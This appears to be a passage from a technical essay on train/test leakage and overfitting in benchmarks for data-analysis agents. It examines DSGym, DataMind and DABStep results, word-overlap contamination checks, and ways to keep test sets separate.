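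In September 2025, DataMind's 14B model averaged 71.2% across DAEval, TableBench (questions about tables) and BIRD (database queries), with one attempt per task. Its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 70.6%, and GPT-5 averaged 69.4%. These scores are averages of three runs, and the gap between the top two is too small to show which model is better.

The 7B model improved far more, from 11.3% to 68.1%, but much of that gain may have come from learning to operate the scaffold. The untrained 14B model, from the same family, scored 56.6% in the same scaffold. A gap that large suggests that the untrained 7B model was failing to operate it.

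In Jupyter Agent's results, switching to a simpler scaffold raised the untrained 4B model's score on the easy DABStep tasks from 38.7% to 52.8%. Training raised it to as much as 75.0%. On the hard tasks, Hugging Face's best result was 3.4%.

### What the 4B model gained

DSGym's trained model did far better than that on the hard tasks. The results below are from January 2026 and appear to come from one attempt per question.

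| Test (number of questions) | Source of seeds? | Qwen3-4B | After DSGym training | DataMind-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRData (251) | Yes | 45.3% | 59.4% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| DABStep, easy (72) | Yes | 58.3% | 77.8% | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| DABStep, hard (378) | Yes | 2.9% | 33.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| DAEval (181) | No | 64.5% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 91.7% |
| DSBio (90) | No | 6.7% | 21.1% | 15.6% | 42.2% |

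The 4B model scored higher than GPT-4o on both parts of DABStep, but lower on QRData (by two questions), DAEval and DSBio. The claim in the paper's abstract that the model outperforms GPT-4o on standardised analysis benchmarks is therefore true of only some of them.

The trained model correctly answered 19 of the 90 biology questions in DSBio, up from 6. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Even if the model had lost all six of its earlier successes and gained 19 new ones, a 19-to-6 split would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, assuming the questions are independent. Nie and colleagues used no biology seeds, so this gain is their best evidence that the training taught something general.

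### Shared questions and shared files

Neither the paper nor its appendix identifies the seed questions or states whether the team removed them from the test. The team removed none of DABStep's hard tasks, because there are 378 of them and one reported score, 33.07%, is 125 of 378. Any seed that came from the hard tasks was therefore also a test question. The seeds could instead have come from a small developer set that Egg and colleagues released with its answers.

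In either case, training and testing use the same data files, because DABStep's questions all concern one company's payments. The agent that wrote the training questions explored the files that the trained model would use in the test.

QRData has more variety, with 195 data sheets for its original 411 questions, but that still averages about two questions per sheet. A training question about a seed's sheet could easily share that sheet with another test question. The trained model's score is consistent with testing on the full cleaned set of 251 questions.

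The agent never received the answers to the seed questions, but the questions it wrote could still overlap with the test. The last filter compared new questions with their seeds, and the paper describes no comparison with the rest of the test. For example, an agent that saw a question about fees in March could have written one about fees in July that was already in DABStep.

### A transferable skill or a fit to the benchmark

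The gains on DAEval and DSBio suggest that the model learned a transferable skill. After training, it took more steps per question and worked more like its teachers, which would help with any unfamiliar file. DataMind's results also support this, because it used neither QRData nor DABStep, yet nearly matched the 4B model on DAEval and came within five questions of it on DSBio.

Scores on the hard DABStep tasks suggest that training on DABStep's own files fitted a model to the benchmark more than it improved its data analysis in general. That model scored 33.1%, while DataMind-7B scored 2.4% and Jupyter Agent 3.4%. The three models differ in other ways, including their teacher models, but a general improvement in data analysis should have raised the other two scores further.

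The hard tasks are variants of 23 core questions, with an average of about 16 variants per question, so knowledge specific to a few questions can help a model solve many tasks. The 4B model solved 114 more tasks, which is about the number of variants for seven core questions.

*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) shows what some of that knowledge might be. In DABStep's table of fee rules, an empty field means that the rule applies to every value. An agent that reads it as "unknown" writes code that runs but gives the wrong fee. Ye gave agents tools for looking up written explanations of such conventions, then removed the text but kept the tools. Each of the four models scored 26 to 36 points higher on the hard tasks with the explanations than without them, about as much as the 4B model gained from training.

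Both effects are probably present. The training seems to have taught the model to inspect files, work in small steps and answer in the right form, which helped on every test. It also seems to have taught it how one company's fees work. The company would find that useful, since it could run a small, cheap model on its own payments. For anyone else, the DSBio result is a better guide, and there the 4B model reached half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. (DAEval is nearly saturated, so coming close to Claude there means less.)

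A cleaner experiment would train a second copy of the model on 2,000 runs from unrelated files, with the same teachers and filters. The difference between the two copies' DABStep scores would measure the effect of the shared files. Testing both copies on another company's payments data would show how much of the skill carries over.

### Levels of separation

"Separate test set" can mean several things, and each kind of separation stops a different leak.

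| What differs between training and test | Leak it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Recalling the answer to a test question | A new question about the same file |
| Data file | Learning a file's columns, values and conventions | Code or results from the same study |
| Repository or paper | Copying the source's code, method or findings | Copies of the material elsewhere |
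| Kind of task | Practising the same analysis or answer format | Habits that please a particular grader |
| Grader | Learning one judge's preferences | Preferences that several judges share |
| Date (the test is newer than the model's training data) | Recalling the test from training | Old data in a new question |

A test set can meet one of these levels of separation without meeting the earlier ones. A question written yesterday about the Titanic passenger list is new by date but uses one of the most familiar datasets. Excluding a repository, as AutoSDT and D3-Gym do, does not exclude copies of the same lesson elsewhere.

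DABStep differs from the training data for DSGym's model at most in its questions. DAEval has different questions and probably different files, but similar tasks. DSBio also has different papers and unfamiliar file formats, although the model still works in the scaffold it trained in.

It is easy to overlook when training and test tasks are written by the same method. *SciDataSailor* (2026) uses one automatic pipeline to make both a training set and a benchmark for exploring scientific data. Even if the two share no questions or files, a model trained on the training set has practised with the pipeline's typical wording and the kinds of hard questions it produces.

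DataMind's weak point was that GPT-4o-mini judged its answers both in training and in most of the tests, so the model could have learned to write answers that this judge scores too highly. Qiao and colleagues rescored several models with a different judge, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. This suggests the ranking is reliable, but GPT-4o-mini could still have inflated only DataMind's scores by a few points. DSGym provides better evidence because it compares answers with the reference by exact match and a small numerical tolerance. DataMind-7B scored 85.8% on DAEval there, so it also does well without GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

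### Word-overlap checks

Teams that build training sets often search them for text from the tests. *WorkBorne* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough search of its training set, which has 15,485 recorded runs of agents doing professional tasks on a command line. Training on this set raised Qwen3.5-27B's single-attempt score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 43.1% to 61.8%, averaged over three runs.

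The main check looks for any 13 consecutive words that also occur in a benchmark's instructions. It covers the training instructions and the complete runs, including the output of the agents' tools. A second check compares instructions by their five-word sequences. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two instructions, their similarity is

J = (sequences in both A and B) / (sequences in A or B).

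Identical texts score 1 and texts with no sequence in common score 0. The highest similarity to any of 350 instructions from three benchmarks was 0.012. Zhou and colleagues also read 33 of the most similar pairs and searched the source files for names and other traces of the benchmarks. They found no overlap.

This is good evidence that nobody copied the tests into the training set, but it does little to rule out paraphrases. For example, DABStep's question "Which card scheme had the highest average fraud rate in 2023?" has 11 words and therefore seven five-word sequences. Changing "highest" to "lowest" changes five of them, which leaves two shared sequences out of 12 distinct ones, a similarity of 0.17. The paraphrase "Find the payment network whose 2023 transactions were most often fraudulent" shares no sequences and scores 0, although it needs the same analysis of the same columns.

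Reading the most similar pairs doesn't solve this, because the score that ranks them also depends on wording, so a paraphrase would be near the bottom of the list.

The checks can also miss shared data. The word checks compare training text with the tests' instructions, so they would not detect a test's data table if it appeared in the training data with a different question. The search for benchmark names might find the table, but not if someone had renamed the file and removed the description. Comparing file contents would find exact copies, and a language model could compare what two questions ask for. Both would take more work, and people would need to check the model's judgements.

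Rewording test questions to guard against memorisation, as DS-1000 does, also makes the originals harder to find in the training data.

### Overfitting by selection

As on Kaggle's public leaderboard, a benchmark score can be too high simply because the developers tried several versions and kept the best.

Hugging Face compared versions of Jupyter Agent trained on two, three, five and seven passes through the data. On the 72 easy DABStep tasks, they scored 63.9%, 73.6%, 75.0% and 70.8%, so the best version solved one more task than the next best and three more than the longest-trained. Because 75.0% is the highest of four scores, it is biased upward as an estimate of that version's success rate. If all four versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed their true success rate by about five points on average. The bias here is probably smaller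 because the versions attempted the same tasks, and it can't explain most of the gain from training.

Scaffolds can overfit in the same way, even without training. Ye reports that the top system on DABStep's validated leaderboard, which scored 89.95% on the hard tasks, tested candidate helper functions against the benchmark's correct answers. The rules allow this. The resulting functions may work very well on these fee questions but be useless for questions that nobody anticipated.

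Even questions set aside for a final test may not reveal the problem. The database company MotherDuck reported that an agent with written guides answered 418 of 419 held-out DABStep questions correctly. Ye replaced the names, dates and thresholds in DABStep's questions with placeholders and found only 113 distinct forms, 27 of which cover three-quarters of the benchmark. Many of the held-out questions therefore probably differed from a question used in development only in the merchant or month.

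Ye tried to avoid this by writing the explanations from DABStep's manual and data description alone, and finalizing them before the first run. With them, the best model scored 77.4% on the hard tasks. The leading system scored 89.95%, but it also has ready-made functions and may use a different model, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting. A more informative result is that Ye's explanations didn't detectably outperform putting the manual in the prompt on the 30 to 38 hard tasks about subjects they didn't cover.

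### Models trained for one kind of test

Qiao and colleagues' comparison of models that started from the same 14B base shows that training can have narrow benefits. The figures are single-attempt success rates, averaged over three runs in 2025.

| Model | DAEval | TableBench | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, in a scaffold that runs code | 71.2% | 57.0% | 41.8% |
| OmniSQL, trained to write database queries | 26.5% | 42.0% | 58.8% |
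| TableLLM, trained on TableBench's training set | 38.3% | 46.4% | 21.0% |
| DataMind | 80.3% | 71.0% | 62.2% |

OmniSQL gained 17 points on BIRD, the database benchmark, and lost 45 on DAEval. Part of that loss comes from the set-up, though some may be overfitting to one kind of task. OmniSQL had to write one complete database query from a description of the tables, while the untrained model could run code and correct itself. TableLLM scored below the untrained model even on TableBench, which suggests that the format was a handicap there too.

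DataMind improved on all three, probably because its training covered both spreadsheets and databases. But some of its training databases came from BIRD's training set, and the team tested it on BIRD's validation set, so the BIRD result doesn't show how well it handles an unfamiliar benchmark. DataMind-7B failed nearly all of the hard DABStep tasks, which were unfamiliar.

### What better separation costs

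The easiest remedy is a validation set, a group of tasks used only for choosing between versions. Hugging Face's *data agent* collection, which builds on the Jupyter Agent data, has 5,000 tasks for training, 144 for checking progress and 250 for the final test. Setting aside validation tasks leaves fewer for training and testing, and a score of 75% on 144 tasks still has a standard error of 3.6 points. Splitting by data file would add protection with little extra work, since the task table names the Kaggle dataset behind each question. A random split by question would leave many datasets on both sides.

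Developers can also freeze their system before the test and publish a digital fingerprint of it, as Ye did. This takes almost no effort and lets others verify that the system hasn't changed since. As Ye acknowledges, it doesn't prove that nobody had read the test questions before the system was frozen.

Private answers make direct copying harder. DABStep keeps most of its answers secret, but Ye still recovered the answers to 59 of its hard tasks from public sources. A public leaderboard, such as Kaggle's, also reveals some information about the answers with each submission unless it limits the number of attempts. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, which matters in science because reference answers are often wrong. BenchGuard found the faults in ScienceAgentBench by examining its reference solutions and graders, which outsiders couldn't do with a fully private test.

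Fresh tasks protect against memorisation and repeated tuning, at least until the next generation of models trains on them. They are expensive when experts have to write them. Changing the months and merchants in old questions is much cheaper, but a model that has learned the core question will pass the new version too. Scores from successive releases are also hard to compare, because a lower score may mean the tasks got harder.

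Holding out whole benchmarks gives the most direct evidence of transfer. Developers choose their training data, scaffold and number of training rounds without looking at the held-out benchmarks, then run the final version on them once. For DSGym's model, that would mean keeping all of DABStep's files out of training, which would remove a good source of difficult training tasks. Several held-out benchmarks would be better than one, since a low score on a single biology benchmark could reflect missing knowledge of biology rather than poor transfer. If the team changes the training after a disappointing result and tests again, the held-out benchmark becomes another validation set.
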